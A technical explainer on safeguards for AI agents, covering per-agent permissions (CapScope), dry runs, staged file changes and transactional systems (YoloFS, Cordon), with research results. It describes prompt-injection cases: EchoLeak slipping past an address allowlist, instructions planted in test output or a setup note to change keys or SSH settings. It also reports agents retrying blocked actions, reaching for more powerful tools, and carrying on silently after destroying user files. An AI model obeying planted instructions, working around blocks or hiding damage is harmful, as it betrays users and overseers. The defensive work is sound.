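Limiting an agent to a list of approved network addresses does not fully prevent data theft, because attackers can also use the large services on the list. If an agent may contact Google Drive, an attacker could get it to put files in a folder that the attacker owns. The EchoLeak attack bypassed such a list. Microsoft had restricted the addresses from which Copilot's answers could load images, but Aim Security found a Microsoft service on the list that would forward the request.

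For someone in Mac's position, giving agents separate connections is probably the most worthwhile precaution. An agent that reads bank accounts and reports only to its owner, with no access to Slack, shared documents or the web, has almost no way to send private data to anyone else. When colleagues need a figure, the owner has to copy it into Slack, which gives the owner a chance to notice what is being posted. But separating the connections on a settings page isn't enough if the agents share a computer where each can use the others' connections.

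The brokerage Robinhood applies the same idea to money. According to American Banker, its accounts for agents keep the agent's funds separate from the customer's other money, set limits and include a kill switch. The customer bears the risk, but if the separation holds, a bad decision can cost only what is in that account.

### CapScope: different permissions for each agent

Separating agents by hand is practical for two or three long-running assistants. A coding agent may create several helper agents for a single task, so Bouras and colleagues automated the separation in a system called CapScope. It works as follows:

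1. Before the agent reads any files, a language model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary software checks this prediction and turns it into a fixed maximum for the task. Nothing the agent reads later can raise the maximum.
3. The main agent hands parts of the work to helper agents and proposes permissions for each. CapScope removes any that exceed the maximum.
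4. CapScope checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it. A permission covers reading or writing inside a particular folder, or running commands that begin in a particular way.

In step 4, CapScope splits compound commands and checks each part, so an agent allowed to run the testing program pytest can't add an unrelated command after it.

Bouras and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks an agent to fix failing tests. An attacker has planted a message in the test output telling the agent to replace a security key in the source code with one the attacker knows. The repair requires changing source code, so any set of permissions for the whole task has to allow it. Under CapScope, one helper runs the tests and another edits the code. The helper that reads the planted message has no permission to write files, so CapScope blocks the change.

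The researchers tested this on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted instructions in five places, such as a code comment or test output, and ran each combination three times. The instructions were for actions that looked like normal maintenance but weren't part of the repair. All the agents ran on Qwen3.5-flash.

| Limits on the agents | Runs in which the planted action took place | Bugs fixed | Average time |
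|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One set of permissions for the whole task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference, because it named obvious dangers such as deleting whole folders, while the planted actions were ordinary. Permissions for the whole task, the level at which MiniScope works, prevented only some of the attacks. Most of the improvement came with CapScope's separate permissions for each agent. The model still tried to carry out the planted action in 34 of CapScope's 75 runs, so the check on each call protected the project, not better judgement by the model.

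All three successful attacks on CapScope came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the software automatically loads for the agent. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can still succeed. A helper may receive more access than its task needs, or planted text may influence how the main agent describes that task, so that the helper receives the permission the attacker wants.

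CapScope had only four more failed repairs in 75 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two of its seven failures came from a maximum that was too narrow. In two others, the helper that ran the tests worked out the right edit, but the edit never reached the helper that could make it. The other three repairs passed their tests but ran out of time.

The delay was larger, with CapScope more than doubling the average time. Five runs that reached the 15-minute limit account for part of this increase, and the median time was 208 seconds. Agents often repeated a blocked action. A user could have ended these attempts by rejecting the first one, but no user was present during the test.

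The planted instructions asked agents to change files or run programs, so the results don't show how well CapScope prevents leaks. Bouras and colleagues state that it isn't designed to keep data confidential. An agent can still copy data from a file it is allowed to read into one it is allowed to write. Its search commands can look outside the folders it has permission to read, and pytest runs the project's own code, which may do things that CapScope never checks. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend also running the agent in a sandbox.

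## Dry runs: previewing actions before they are carried out

An agent with permission to trash mail can trash messages the user wants to keep. A dry run gives a person or a checking program a chance to catch a wrong choice before it takes effect. Programmers have long used dry runs for commands that are hard to undo, and their tools show what a preview can and can't catch.

### Dry runs in ordinary software

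People often use the file-copying program rsync for backups. Its --delete option removes files from the destination that no longer exist at the source, so naming an empty folder as the source can wipe a backup. The manual recommends trying --dry-run first, which compares the two sides and lists what rsync would copy, change or delete, without changing anything. The itemised list should match a real run exactly, "barring intentional trickery and system call failures". A full disk could cause such a failure, and a dry run wouldn't reveal it because it sends no file contents and so doesn't test whether they fit.

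A later real run compares the source and destination again instead of following the earlier list. If files have vanished from the source since the dry run, rsync deletes them from the destination too. The --max-delete option limits the number of deletions, even if nobody read the preview. Once rsync reaches the limit, it skips the remaining deletions and reports how many it skipped.

Terraform creates and changes servers, databases and other cloud resources to match a description in text files. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, its plan command reads the current state of the resources, compares it with the description and proposes changes. It doesn't carry them out, so the cloud provider could still reject a change, for instance because the account has reached a quota.

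Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, can process a trial request on its server. *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for this feature, states that the server runs its usual checks, fills in default settings and returns the result without saving it. An older form of dry run only prints the request that the user's computer would send, so it can't show what the server would reject or change.

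Some organisations connect their own checking programs to the server, and one of these might make a real change during a dry run, such as creating a record elsewhere. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that Kubernetes therefore processes a dry run only if those programs declare that they have no side effects in this mode. During a dry run, no software starts and the server contacts no external systems, according to Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*. A request can therefore pass even if the program it would launch crashes immediately.

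### Four kinds of preview for an agent

A preview of an agent's actions can come from the agent itself, from software that intercepts its calls, from the service it calls, or from a language model that predicts the effects.

| Preview | What goes in | What comes out | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's statement of its plan | The user's request and whatever else the agent has read | A description in ordinary language | The agent may leave something out or do something different afterwards |
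| A list of captured tool calls | The calls the agent makes, which software holds back | Exact operations and arguments | It shows requests, not effects, and one broad call can have many effects |
| The service's own simulation | The exact request and the service's current data | The result the service would return, or an error | It omits effects outside the service, and the data may change later |
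| Effects predicted by a language model | The call and a description or record of the data | A predicted response or list of effects | The model may invent effects or miss real ones |

After the Yue incident, OpenClaw's rule was to show the plan, get approval and then execute. This relies on the agent's own account of its plan, and a hijacked agent could describe a harmless plan and carry out a different one. Ordinary software generates the list of captured calls and the service's simulation from the requests themselves, so they show a deletion whether or not the agent mentions it. A prediction is still a model's description, even though it may come from a separate model, and text planted in an email could mislead both models if both read it.

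A captured list is complete only if every call that can change something passes through the software that captures it. The list is more informative when the tools are narrow. "Trash message 4172" is easy to check, while a single call that runs a script might delete a thousand files.

Software can check a captured list before anyone sees it. *CamAgent* (2026), a system for analysing wildlife photographs, checks the names, arguments and dependencies of all planned calls before running any. It can reject a call but doesn't rewrite the plan. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a similar check on 9,930 shell commands. The check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. All the false alarms came from comparing a command's options with the program's help text, which is sometimes incomplete. But a valid command can still delete the wrong files,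 so this check catches malformed actions better than unwanted ones.

Most mail and file services don't offer a dry-run request, although the paper on GoEX, an experimental system for running agents' actions, proposes that they add one. To preview email actions, a developer therefore usually has to capture the agent's calls and look up the messages they refer to.

### Predicting effects with a language model

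ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, used GPT-4 to simulate tools. When an agent called a tool, GPT-4 wrote a plausible response without carrying out the action. The aim was to find dangerous behaviour before release, not to show a user what an agent was about to do. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), ToolEmu covered 311 tools and 144 test cases, and an evaluation took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in real test environments. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it found to be real risks. A developer can sort through the false alarms, but a user deciding whether to approve a deletion needs a more reliable prediction.

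Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested directly whether models can predict what a call will do. They gave seven models the complete data before the call, the call itself and the tool's program code. The models had to predict the tool's response and the resulting data in 400 cases from 167 simulated environments. When a call changed nothing, they predicted the resulting data correctly in 97 to 100% of cases on average. Accuracy fell sharply when the data did change, as in these results for DeepSeek-V3.2:

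| Number of changes the call made | Response predicted correctly | Resulting data predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

A single wrong value counted as a failure, and some values, such as clock times, may not have been in the data the models received. The models also answered without extended reasoning, so the figures probably understate what current models can do. Still, the difference between the columns is a problem for previews, because a model can correctly predict that a tool will report success but be wrong about what the tool changed. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change the system without producing any informative output, so even a perfect prediction of the output may reveal little about the change.

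Training models for this task can improve their predictions. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for it predicted the resulting data better than all seven general models. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained models on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict what terminals, websites, phone apps and other tools will return. These models outperformed leading general models, but they too learn to predict the visible output.

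A simulator can also be ordinary code. *MCP-Persona* (2026) imitates 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with code based on their observed behaviour. On two measures of text similarity, this simulator's responses scored roughly three times as high as those of a simulator based only on documentation. The documentation-based simulator tended to return generic error messages.

Some systems use predictions to block actions automatically. *SafePred* (2026) predicts the consequences of each action by an agent that operates a computer. It made the agent safer in tests, but some open models without special training misclassified reasonable exploration as a serious risk.

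In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared using predictions to block an agent's actions with only showing the agent the predictions. In simulated office-style workflows, blocking raised a 100-point safety score by 2.7 to 10.1 points for the four agent models tested. Blocking also used 6.3 times as much text processing, and three of the four models completed less of their work. Showing the predictions as advice changed the score by −3.4 to +2.6 points. Some of the safety gains persisted when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, whatever the prediction is.

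*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) recommends treating simulated outcomes as uncertain hypotheses. A preview could therefore label predicted effects as predictions and show them separately from the exact calls.

### Previewing an inbox clean-up

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old newsletters out of an inbox, and the agent selects 1,200 messages. If the agent asks for approval by saying only "I will delete old newsletters", the user would be approving the deletion without knowing what the agent counts as old, which senders it counts as newsletters, or whether it will move the messages to the trash or delete them permanently.

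A broker could produce a better preview. It holds back the agent's calls and looks up each message by its identifier, a fixed code that the mail service assigns to it. The sender, date and subject therefore come from the mail service instead of the agent. The preview states that the action is to move 1,200 messages to the trash, and groups them by sender:

| Sender | Messages | Opened by the user |
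|---|---|---|
| Clothing shop | 540 | 12 |
| Daily news digest | 310 | 41 |
| Travel company | 205 | 38 |
| Software company | 98 | 9 |
| Primary school | 31 | 31 |
| Nine other senders | 16 | 5 |

The school stands out because the user opened every message from it. Below the table, the broker lists exceptions, meaning messages with some sign that they aren't ordinary newsletters:

- 6 that the user replied to
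- 11 with attachments
- 5 from the travel company with "booking" in the subject.

The user removes the school's 31 messages and the 5 bookings, which leaves 1,164. Anyone who wants to check every message can use the full list of identifiers, but the counts and exceptions already show the two most likely mistakes.

The preview can also show a random sample. If 60 of the 1,200 messages were mistakes, a sample of 20 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one. If only 12 were mistakes, the chance would be about 18%. A sample is fairly good at revealing that the agent has misunderstood the task, but poor at finding a few valuable messages among many worthless ones. The exceptions are better for finding those, if the broker looks for the right signs. The broker should also choose the sample itself, because a hijacked agent could pick 20 worthless messages.

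### Carrying out exactly the approved list

This preview would be of little use if the agent then ran a new search for old newsletters and trashed whatever it found. Terraform avoids this problem by letting users save a plan to a file. When someone applies that plan, Terraform performs only the changes listed in it, according to HashiCorp. Without a saved plan, the apply command makes a new one and asks the user to approve it, as HashiCorp's *Command* explains.

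A mail broker could work in a similar way:

1. The broker saves the operation and the 1,164 identifiers when the user approves them.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry, and stores it with the approval.
3. Before acting, it checks that the list still matches the fingerprint.
4. It sends those calls to the mail service itself, without asking the model to write them again.
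5. It refuses any other call to trash mail until the user has approved a new preview.
6. The approval expires after one use, or after a fixed time if nobody uses it.

The list has to refer to messages by identifier, not by position (such as "the first 1,164 in the inbox"), because one new email would shift every position. Althoubi measured a similar problem in code edits. When a file had shifted by one line, edits that referred to line numbers corrupted 99.1% of files without raising an error. Edits that instead quoted the text to be replaced failed without corrupting the file if they could not find that text.

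### Private data in previews

A dry run prevents changes, but it still has to read the user's data. An agent can count messages by sender using only their headers, which Gmail's gmail.metadata scope exposes, but it has to read the bodies to judge messages by their content. An instruction planted in a message body can then influence the agent while it prepares the preview.

The software must hold back any action that could send data out, including opening a web page, as well as any action that changes the mailbox. Otherwise, data could leak before the user sees the preview.

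The saved preview is sensitive too. HashiCorp warns that Terraform's plan files contain sensitive values in clear text, even if Terraform hides them on screen. A saved inbox preview would contain the names of the user's correspondents and perhaps subject lines with login codes, so the broker should protect the file and delete it when the task ends.

### Tasks with several steps

Trashing 1,164 messages is easy to preview because no deletion depends on another. In many tasks, though, later calls need results that a dry run doesn't produce. If the user asks an agent to create a folder for tax documents, move this year's receipts into it, share it with an accountant and email the accountant a link, the folder doesn't exist during the dry run, so the agent has no folder identifier to use in the move and no link to put in the email.

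Dry runs in Kubernetes have the same limit. If a user tests a request to create an object and then a request to update it, the second test returns a "not found" error because the first saved nothing. Both requests might succeed in a real run.

When a later call only passes along a value that doesn't exist yet, the preview can show a placeholder. Terraform displays "(known after apply)" for values such as the address that a cloud provider will assign to a new server, according to phoenixNAP's *terraform plan Command*. A placeholder would work for the tax folder, since the user can approve sending the accountant a link to it without seeing the link.

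A placeholder doesn't help when the agent has to read a result before deciding what to do. If the user asks it to get quotes from three suppliers and order from the cheapest, nobody can list the order before the quotes arrive. The software could handle this in several ways:

- It could stop after the requests for quotes and show a new preview when the replies arrive. Each preview would be accurate, but the user would have to return to the task.
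- It could have a language model guess the replies and preview an order based on them. Zhao and colleagues found that predictions of risk became much less reliable further ahead, so this is likely to work worst on long tasks.
- It could ask the user to approve a rule, such as ordering from the lowest bidder for up to $500, and check the eventual order against it. PAuth does something similar with signed values from each service.

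Stopping is probably worth the interruption when an order can't be cancelled. If the task involves files, the agent can often avoid the problem by actually running the whole task on a copy.

### Changes after the preview

Even an accurate preview can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 simulated agent tasks involving tools such as inboxes, calendars and cloud drives. In 56 of them, one call read some data and a later call depended on that data being unchanged. They combined pairs of calls into single operations, which cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in a simulated Slack workspace. But with a preview, a person reviews the action between the two calls, so the gap may last minutes or hours.

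With a fixed list, new mail can't become part of the clean-up, but the approved messages can still change. The user might star a newsletter or reply to it before the broker acts. The broker should therefore check each message again just before trashing it. It can check whether the message's version number has changed, or whether the condition that made the action acceptable still holds.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these checks on 16 administrative operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting access. In one, an agent sees that a data snapshot has passed validation and decides to promote it to official use, but someone else changes the record first. Promoting the snapshot is now unsafe if validation has failed, but still fine if only an audit field was updated. Both changes raise the version number from 17 to 18, so a version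 check blocks the promotion either way. A condition check, which tests whether the snapshot is still valid and eligible, blocks it only in the unsafe case.

The researchers ran 3,520 trials of each check on a real database, using prepared actions and triggering changes at the worst possible moment:

| Check before acting | Unsafe actions | Actions blocked after a harmless change | Safe outcomes |
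|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has this item's version changed? | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Does the condition still hold? | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The middle column covers only the 1,600 trials with harmless changes, and the last column also counts trials in which someone else had already made the intended change. Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so the percentages don't show how often either kind of change happens in real accounts.

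The condition check did best because its conditions covered every harmful change in the main test. In a further test with five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval, it let all five unsafe actions through. The version check blocked three of them because those hazards changed the item's version number. A version check can therefore catch a change that nobody anticipated, but it also causes more unnecessary interruptions.

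The right check depends on the action. Before trashing a newsletter, the broker could check that the user hasn't starred, moved or replied to it since the preview. A version check might cancel the deletion just because the user opened the message. A version check is better for overwriting a document, since the agent would otherwise destroy any edit made after the preview. Before sending a reply, the broker should at least check that no newer message has arrived in the conversation.

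Ideally, the service performs the check and the action as one operation. If the service doesn't allow this, a broker can check first and act immediately afterwards, which leaves a very short gap. In Zheng and colleagues' trials, this failed whenever a harmful change happened in that gap. When changes happened at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe in any setting, compared with 66.0% of attempts without a check in one busy setting.

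The broker also has to keep its own record of the version it read. Zheng and colleagues tested 3,456 actions proposed by three small open models. Each proposal had to include the version number the model had been given, but one model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number in 43.7% of its proposals. Across the three models, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes when the version check used the models' numbers, and none did when it used the broker's record. The unsafe changes happened because a wrong number sometimes matched the new version.

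If a check fails for one newsletter, the broker can skip that message, trash the rest and report what it skipped. It should also give the agent the reason. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, small models tried an unsafe action again after 48.2% of blocks when they received only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate was 1.6% when they received the failed condition and the current value. The check also applies to repeated attempts, but an agent that keeps getting unexplained errors may try a more powerful tool instead, as several models did in Parkinson and colleagues' tests.

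## Staging changes to files

In the tax-folder example, a dry run got stuck because the new folder didn't exist when the agent needed to put receipts in it. The agent can avoid this by working on a shadow copy, a separate view of the files that shows its changes but leaves the originals untouched. It can create the folder there, move the receipts into it and check the result. Someone then reviews the differences, and the software either commits them to the originals or discards them.

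### Copies, overlays, Git branches and snapshots

The simplest shadow copy is a second copy of the whole folder. A copy-on-write overlay requires less copying, because it shows the agent the original files and copies each one only when the agent first changes it. Git, which records versions of files, can keep the agent's work on a separate line of versions called a branch. A snapshot instead saves the state of the files at one moment, and the agent then works on the originals.

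Suppose an agent is tidying a folder of notes. It rewrites plan.txt, deletes old.txt and then lists the folder to check its work. In the table, the Git branch has its own working folder, called a worktree.

| Step | Copied folder | Overlay | Git branch | Snapshot taken first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite plan.txt | Changes the copy | Copies plan.txt to a separate layer and changes it there | Changes the branch's version | Changes the original |
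| Delete old.txt | Removes it from the copy | Adds a marker that hides the original | Removes it from the branch's folder | Removes the original |
| List the folder | Shows the copy | Combines the layer with the originals, leaving out hidden files | Shows the branch's folder | Shows the changed originals |
| Review | Compare the two folders | Compare the layer with the originals | Compare the branch with the main version | Compare the folder with the snapshot |
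| Commit | Copy the changes back and repeat the deletion | Apply the layer to the originals | Merge the branch | Keep the originals as they now are |
| Rollback | Delete the copy | Discard the layer | Delete the branch and its folder | Restore the snapshot |

In Git, a "commit" only saves a version on a branch. Merging that branch makes the agent's work part of the main version.

A snapshot makes recovery possible, but the agent's changes still take effect immediately. If the folder synchronises with a cloud service, the service receives each change as the agent makes it, and other people may see or use the changed files before anyone reviews them. The other three methods avoid this, as long as the copy isn't in a synchronised folder.

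*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, an overlay for agents. When an agent opens a file, BranchFS searches the agent's own layer, then any layers beneath it, and finally the original files. If it finds a deletion marker first, it reports that the file doesn't exist. Without the marker, a deleted file would reappear the next time the agent looked for it, because the original is still there. To commit, BranchFS applies the deletions and then copies the changed files.

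BranchFS also lets an agent try several solutions to a problem at once, each on its own branch. When the first branch commits, BranchFS invalidates the others, because they started from files that have since changed.

### Cost and coverage

A full copy takes time and disk space in proportion to the folder's size. A Git worktree also duplicates all the files, according to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), and Git handles text much better than large or binary files such as photos. An overlay takes little time or disk space until the agent changes something. BranchFS creates a branch in under 350 microseconds, however large the folder is, and commits small changes in under a millisecond. But BranchFS copies a whole file even if the agent changes only one byte, which is slow for a long video.

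Overlays can also slow down as layers accumulate. In measurements from *TClone* (2026), a system that copies a live desktop for agents to work in, reading unchanged data took about 1.3 milliseconds with no extra layers and 5.7 milliseconds with 50.

For most users, which files a staging tool covers matters more than how fast it runs. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Among the reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved damage or leaks outside the project folder, so a copy of that folder alone would have missed much of the harm. Git also misses some files inside the folder. Programmers often tell it to ignore files that contain passwords or are very large, and it can't restore a version it never recorded. An agent can also delete the .git folder, where Git keeps its history.

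Some coding agents have their own undo feature, but it can miss some changes. Wang and Zheng note that Claude Code's snapshots of individual files don't capture changes made by shell commands, such as those that install packages.

Even a complete copy of the files leaves several things unprotected:

- The originals, if the agent can still write to them. A sandbox has to block this, or a command that names the original folder will bypass the copy.
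- Anything the agent does over the network. If it runs a program's tests on a copy and one test deletes records from an online database, discarding the copy doesn't bring them back.
- Secrets in the files. The agent can read a password in a copy as easily as in the original, and then send it to someone.

### Edits the user makes in the meantime

If the user edits plan.txt while the agent is rewriting its own version, copying the agent's version back will erase the user's edit. Rolling the whole folder back to a snapshot also undoes whatever the user did after the agent started.

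Git can merge changes to different parts of a text file and leaves conflicts for the user to resolve, but it usually can't merge changes to photos or spreadsheets. BranchFS avoids conflicts by making the originals read-only while a branch is open. This is safe but inconvenient if the agent works for hours on files the user needs. *TClone* aims to merge the agent's changes with those the user makes at the same time.

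With a plain copy, the software can use a version check like the one for previews and let the user sort out any original that has changed since the agent started. Ideally it also checks files that the agent only read. If the agent calculated a total from a budget that the user has since corrected, a report containing that total is wrong even though nobody else edited it.

For an ordinary folder of documents or photos, a full copy is probably the best choice if the disk has room, because it needs no special software and is easy to understand. The user should give the agent the copy and keep the originals out of its reach. Making a backup and letting the agent work on the originals is better than nothing, but it has the weaknesses of a snapshot.

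### How a shadow copy would have saved 883 photos

*Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)* is a first-hand account by a user of the AI code editor Cursor. The user asked the agent to rename about 883 photos, keeping the number in each name, and to leave about 250 other files in the folder alone. The agent wrote a loop that took part of each new name from BASH_REMATCH, a variable that the shell program bash fills in. The user's Mac was running a different shell, zsh, where the variable was empty, so every photo got the same name and overwrote the one before. One file of about 50 KB remained, and the user found no local snapshots to restore the rest from.

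With an overlay, and taking the user's approximate numbers as exact, the same mistake would have gone like this:

1. The software starts an empty layer over the folder's 1,133 files.
2. The agent runs its loop. The first rename hides a photo's old name and shows the photo under the new one. The second rename puts another photo under that same new name, replacing the first in the agent's view.
3. When the loop ends, the agent's view contains 251 files: the 250 others and one renamed photo.
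4. The software compares this view with the originals and finds one renamed photo and 882 missing ones. A correct run would show 883 renamed and none missing.
5. The user or the software discards the layer. All 1,133 originals are still there, and the agent can try again in the right shell.

A person can notice the problem in step 4 without understanding the script. Software could also catch it, since renaming files should never change how many there are.

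A dry run would also have caught this mistake. A reply in the thread, apparently from Cursor's staff, recommended printing every rename command before running any of them, which would have shown the same destination 883 times. But a list of commands can look right and still fail when the agent runs it, as seems to have happened with Google's Gemini CLI in July 2025. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), product manager Anuraag Gupta asked the agent to move a folder's contents into a new folder. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent didn't detect this and went on to move the files, which disappeared. Someone reading the plan beforehand would have had little reason to object.

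It isn't clear how Gupta's files were lost. He concluded that they had overwritten one another, as the photos did. But one commenter, in a copy of the Hacker News discussion on frontpage, quotes him as saying that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and analysed the failure with AI help. Another objects that Windows refuses to move several files to the same name. A shadow copy would have shown that files were missing, whatever the cause, but it would have shown where they went only if it included the parent folder, because the agent's command pointed there.

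### A file system built for agents

The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied suggest that users often can't rely on an agent to report such damage. In the reports that described the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In those that covered whether the user could recover, 40% of cases involved permanent loss. People are more likely to report dramatic failures, so these figures don't show how often agents cause harm or how serious it usually is.

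Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a file system for Linux that stages an agent's changes anywhere on the disk, not just in one folder. It works as follows:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS stages every change, including those made by scripts that the command starts.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot of the staged files and shows the agent which ones the command created, changed or deleted.
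3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to the state before that command and try another approach.
4. At the end, the user reviews the overall changes and commits or discards them. YoloFS doesn't let the agent commit its own work.

Rollback can't undo an agent's having read a secret, so YoloFS also controls reading. By default it asks the user before a command reads from their home folder, where programs often keep keys. The user sees which file the command is trying to open and can allow or deny access to it from then on.

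YoloFS stores file contents separately from file names, so it can rename a large file without copying it, while OverlayFS, Linux's standard overlay, copies the whole file. Ordinary reads in YoloFS also don't go through old snapshots, so they don't slow down as snapshots accumulate. In the researchers' tests, OverlayFS could not go beyond about 50 snapshots.

To see whether agents would use this information, the researchers designed 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. In one, a program that was supposed to check code for errors deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, caused the damage in 10 tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, the original files survived in all 11, and the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 without being told to look for it.

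In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage as a normal part of the task. One script copied a project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent detected the deletion but treated it as normal for that kind of script. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but the test didn't measure whether real users would. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easier to spot than it would be among thousands of changes.

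YoloFS may also reduce interruptions. In 112 simple file tasks, it prompted the user for permission 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. The success rates were almost the same (99% and 98%).

YoloFS was nearly as fast as an ordinary file system. In a realistic test that involved repeatedly changing and rebuilding the Linux kernel, it added only 3.5 seconds, which it needed to commit more than 100,000 files at the end. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS. BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug, so its fast branch creation is a poor guide to its speed in use. The developers of YoloFS ran these comparisons and had a reason to want it to do well. YoloFS also needs Linux, so it would not have helped the Mac user who lost the photos.

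### Treating a whole task as one transaction

YoloFS stages changes to files but not messages, purchases or changes to online accounts. Many tasks combine file changes with these other actions, and committing only some of the steps can leave the results inconsistent, such as an email that refers to a file the user has discarded. Databases solve a similar problem with transactions, which are groups of operations that take effect together or not at all.

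*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes extending this idea to agents. A task's effects would become visible only after all the required steps and checks had succeeded. If something failed, the system would roll back what it could and use compensating actions for the rest. A version the researchers built for data analysis improved on existing agents by 10.6% on benchmarks. This is evidence that checking each stage improves the work, but not that it prevents damage to accounts.

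Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that applies transactions to both files and outgoing actions. Cordon sits between the agent and its tools, like a broker, and has four main parts:

- **Shadow state** holds the agent's changes to files. The agent can read its own changes, but nobody else sees them before the commit.
- **An outbox** holds messages and other outgoing actions. Each entry records the destination, the content and whether anyone has authorised it.
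- **A lineage record** tracks which results the agent derived from which data.
- **A final check** examines the whole task before Cordon commits the files or releases anything from the outbox.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that investigates a service outage. The agent has to read the service's log, summarise the failures, write a note about how to fix them and tell the team on Slack. The log also contains an API key, a credential that lets anyone who has it use another service.

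1. The agent reads the log. Cordon records the result as containing a secret.
2. The agent writes a summary. Cordon records that the summary comes from the log.
3. The agent writes the note, which goes into shadow state.
4. The agent posts the summary to Slack. Cordon puts the message in the outbox and records that it comes from the summary.
5. At the final check, Cordon traces the message back through the summary to the log. If nobody has authorised sending data from that log to Slack, the check fails.
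6. Cordon cancels the message and discards the note. If its rules allow a person to approve the message, it can instead hold the message until someone does.

Each of these calls would look reasonable if checked on its own, since the agent needs to read the log and the team expects a message. A filter that searched outgoing messages for keys might catch an exact copy but miss a key that the agent had encoded or split up. Cordon's check traces where the message came from, so it doesn't depend on finding the key in the text.

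This can also block harmless messages, such as a summary that reads only "the payment service failed 40 times" but comes from a log containing a key. If Cordon asks users to approve every such message, they may start doing so without looking. And if Cordon doesn't detect the secret in the log in step 1, tracing the message back to the log won't help.

The final check also applies other rules. For example, untrusted content can't justify a change to sensitive settings unless the check specifically allows it, and a task can't delete more files than a set limit. Each approval covers only one action to one destination, and it expires.

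### Committing files and messages together

Cordon can't make files and messages take effect at the same moment, so a crash could interrupt the commit halfway. Before committing, Cordon saves a list of the staged files, the planned deletions and the waiting messages. After a crash, it compares this list with the files. If they are consistent, it finishes the commit; otherwise, it rolls the files back.

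Messages are harder to handle because it may be unclear whether one was sent before the crash, and Cordon can't recall a message after sending it. Cordon resends a message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Each outbox entry has a unique identifier to prevent duplicates. If the outcome remains unclear, Cordon records the available information so that a person can decide what to do.

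### Cordon's results

Chen and colleagues built 45 test workflows in areas such as coding, office work and customer support. Each involved one of five risks, such as sending out a secret, changing a sensitive file through an ordinary-looking command or deleting many files. All ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Protection | Stopped before taking effect | Noticed too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
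| Defences modelled on existing practice | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one workflow, a setup note included an instruction to run a helper command that secretly changed the settings for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. The command appeared routine when only the tool call was checked. Cordon ran it in shadow state, found the change to the settings and blocked it. In another workflow, a clean-up command deleted many files in a folder the agent was allowed to change. A sandbox would have allowed this, but the number of deletions exceeded Cordon's limit.

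The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of failure Cordon is meant to catch and used Cordon's own rules to define violations. An independent team might include harms that those rules don't cover.

The figure of 14 out of 45 also needs careful interpretation. The researchers modelled nine types of defence, including sandboxes, filters on outgoing text and checks on tool calls, and tested each on five workflows. They didn't test all nine together, though a careful organisation might combine them. They also tested some defences against risks those defences weren't designed for, and an output filter, for instance, isn't meant to stop a deletion.

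Cordon could stop a harmful action before it took effect by asking for approval rather than refusing it outright. In timing tests on the same workflows, it generated 36 to 45 approval events, depending on how the researchers had set the answers. In real use, the protection would therefore depend partly on what the user approved.

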